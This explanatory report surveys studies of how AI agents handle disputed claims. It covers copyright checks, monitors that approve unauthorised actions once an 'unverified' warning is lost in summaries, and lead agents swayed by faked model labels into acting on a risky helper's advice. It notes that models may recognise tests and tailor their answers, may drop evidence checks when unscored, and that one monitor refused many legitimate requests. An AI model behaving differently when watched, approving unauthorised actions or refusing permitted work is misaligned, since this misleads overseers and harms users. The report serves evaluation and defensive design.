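A developer could run the same experiment on disputed claims by teaching one copy of the agent that graders prefer quick removals and another that they prefer careful checks. Telling the agent this in a prompt would be easier but less reliable, because a capable model may recognize the test and tailor its answer to the tester. Random checks of closed disputes would also show whether the agent keeps asking for evidence once nobody scores its replies.

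### Compliance when the user is impatient

Some tests cover false claims to authority and unprompted reports to outsiders. Three studies from 2026 measure other skills that an agent needs to handle disputed claims. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents check the rights to a picture before using it. Eleven models available by December 2025 had to choose pictures for a commercial website, merchandise or an investor presentation. Half of the 200 photographs were in the public domain and half were copyrighted. The researchers matched the two groups in appearance, so an agent could tell them apart only by reading the information attached to each file.

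The request came in four versions. Here is how often two of the models, and people doing the same task, chose a copyrighted picture for the website.

| What the user said | Claude 4.5 Opus | Llama-4-Scout | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about copyright | 38.3% | 49.6% | 35.7% |
| Respect copyright | 10.8% | 24.2% | 0% |
| Hurry | 40.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licenses | 19.6% | 64.6% | 46.7% |

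Without a reminder, Llama-4-Scout did no better than chance, which is about 50%. A reminder helped every model. Compared with saying nothing about licenses, telling the agent not to worry about them made all four open models do worse but all seven proprietary models do better. Hui and colleagues suggest that even a dismissive mention of licenses may have led the proprietary models to take them into account.

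The researchers also read the records of 100 violations. In about 45% of them, the agent never opened the copyright information. In about 25%, it looked at the information but used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed that a file in the project folder was already licensed. An agent handling the lamp might similarly assume that the shop has checked every product it sells.

The models are a year old, so the rates are probably out of date. The test also can't detect excessive caution, because every task could be completed with a lawful picture and agents weren't penalized for taking longer to find one.

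### When "unverified" disappears

Companies increasingly split work among several agents, which pass each other summaries. Suppose the first agent writes, "A rival says the lamp is counterfeit, but nobody has checked." The second shortens this to "counterfeit lamp". The third can't tell from the summary that the claim is unproved, and deletes the listing.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested eleven models as monitors that approved or refused actions proposed by other agents. Forty of the actions, such as giving a contractor access to data, were acceptable only if someone had authorized them. Hu kept the action and the claim of authorization the same but removed the words that marked the claim as one agent's unverified assertion. Approval rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, both small open models. Marking the claim as verified raised approval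 hardly any further, so these monitors treated a claim with no stated verification status almost the same as a verified one.

When models did ordinary summarizing of notes for an agent's memory, they dropped the warning's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases. When a note passed through a summarizer and then a memory model, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 5% or less when the warning was intact. A better summarizer kept the warning's wording 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summarizer tended to state the authorization first and put the warning at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim.

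Hu also instructed the monitors to reject any authorization that nobody had verified. Two models then correctly distinguished verified from unverified authorizations, a smaller one became more vulnerable, and Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many legitimate requests. Most of the models in the study are small, and stronger ones may do better. Regardless of the model, Hu recommends storing a claim's status in a separate data field attached to the claim, which no summarizer can rewrite.

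### Trusting a name over the evidence

Agents can also trust a familiar name over evidence. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested lead agents that delegate work to four helpers, in 1,890 tasks. One helper had a risky goal, such as running a cleanup tool that deletes too much, and the other three were trustworthy. The lead agent could often see labels showing which model each helper was, or whether it belonged to the lead agent's own model family, but the researchers could falsify these labels.

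The lead agent obtained the risky helper's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and 74.6% when they were reversed. In the study's worked examples, the mix of helpers changed along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference. When another helper contradicted the risky answer, lead agents still acted on the risky answer in 72% of cases on average. When they consulted all four helpers and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available 84% of the time but determined the outcome only 25% of the time.

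The harmful advice still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the lead agent changed its mind before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it changed its mind afterwards. However, checking before acting increased the average task time from 153 seconds to 341 with one model and one set of agent software.

Hiding the labels was the most consistent remedy. Proving that the labels were genuine increased the final harm in all three software setups, though only slightly in one, presumably because a proven name is even more persuasive. Relying on signed credentials therefore carries a risk. If a famous lamp maker signs a complaint, the agent can give some weight to that maker's record of accurate complaints, but the signature shouldn't outweigh an invoice from the same maker. A developer can test whether names sway the agent by swapping them on matched complaints and seeing whether the decisions change.

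None of these three studies includes a dispute in which a claimant demands action against a respondent who can answer, so the results don't show whether an agent would notify the respondent, take the reply seriously or give reasons. The studies also don't measure how much effort an honest claimant has to make, or test whether an agent would restore a listing after learning that it had removed the wrong one.

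### What developers should publish

A developer who says that an agent handles claims fairly should publish figures that others can check:

- The rates of wrongful actions and missed claims, separately for each kind of claim. An agent could be wrong about 2% of 900 trademark complaints and 32% of 100 account-recovery requests and still report an overall error rate of 5%.
- How often the agent acts on the same claim with sound, missing, irrelevant and forged evidence. A large gap between sound and forged evidence shows that the agent is judging what it receives.
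- How many questions an honest claimant has to answer, how long the process takes, and how many honest claimants give up.
- How often the agent reverses a wrong decision after new evidence arrives, and how often it reverses a right one after an empty objection. Without the second figure, an agent that gave in to everyone would look excellent.

Each figure should be reported with the number of cases it is based on. If an agent makes no wrongful decisions in 100 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. That might be acceptable for hiding a listing, but not for giving away accounts.

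The developer should also say who played the claimants. A fixed script becomes easy once an agent has trained on similar ones, but a person or another model trying to win will change tactics after each refusal. Results from both kinds of test would show how much the agent's performance depends on familiar wording.

### Checks that belong outside the model

Some steps in the procedure have exact answers, and ordinary software can enforce those steps better than training can. Software can block the deletion of a listing until someone has saved a copy, release a hold on its end date, and stop an agent from exceeding its permissions. It can also keep a claim marked as unverified until a recorded check changes its status.

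In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) tested a program that sets in advance which checks can justify each conclusion, records their results and rejects any conclusion they don't support. In 480 tasks based on public records, an agent that could read these requirements still reached unjustified conclusions 26.7% of the time without the program, but reached none with it. The program works when the requirements are correct and each check has a definite result, such as whether a record contains a published safety notice.

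Better tools can also prevent mistakes that a careful agent has no way to notice. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer, with the same name and zip code as the first, to a simulated shop. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 older models changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then made the tool require a street address before returning any account. The older models stopped changing the wrong account and completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66% when there was no second customer. But this check would not stop an impostor who knows the customer's address.

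These results support the objection that training an agent to ask for evidence may add little if software can block bad actions, especially since nobody can be sure the agent will keep asking when it is no longer graded. The objection is largely right for permissions and account changes.

The lamp is different because no fixed rule can determine whether photographs prove it is counterfeit. Suppose an agent would remove 100 genuine lamps because of false complaints, costing each honest seller $1,500, but software blocks every removal that has no photographs attached. If 20 of the complaints include photographs, the software reduces the sellers' total losses from $150,000 to $30,000, saving $120,000. An agent trained to examine the photographs might catch 15 of those 20, saving another $22,500.

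Dishonest rivals will soon learn that the software requires photographs. If 80 of the 100 false complaints include them, the software prevents only $30,000 of the loss. An agent that still catches three-quarters of the false photographs saves another $90,000.
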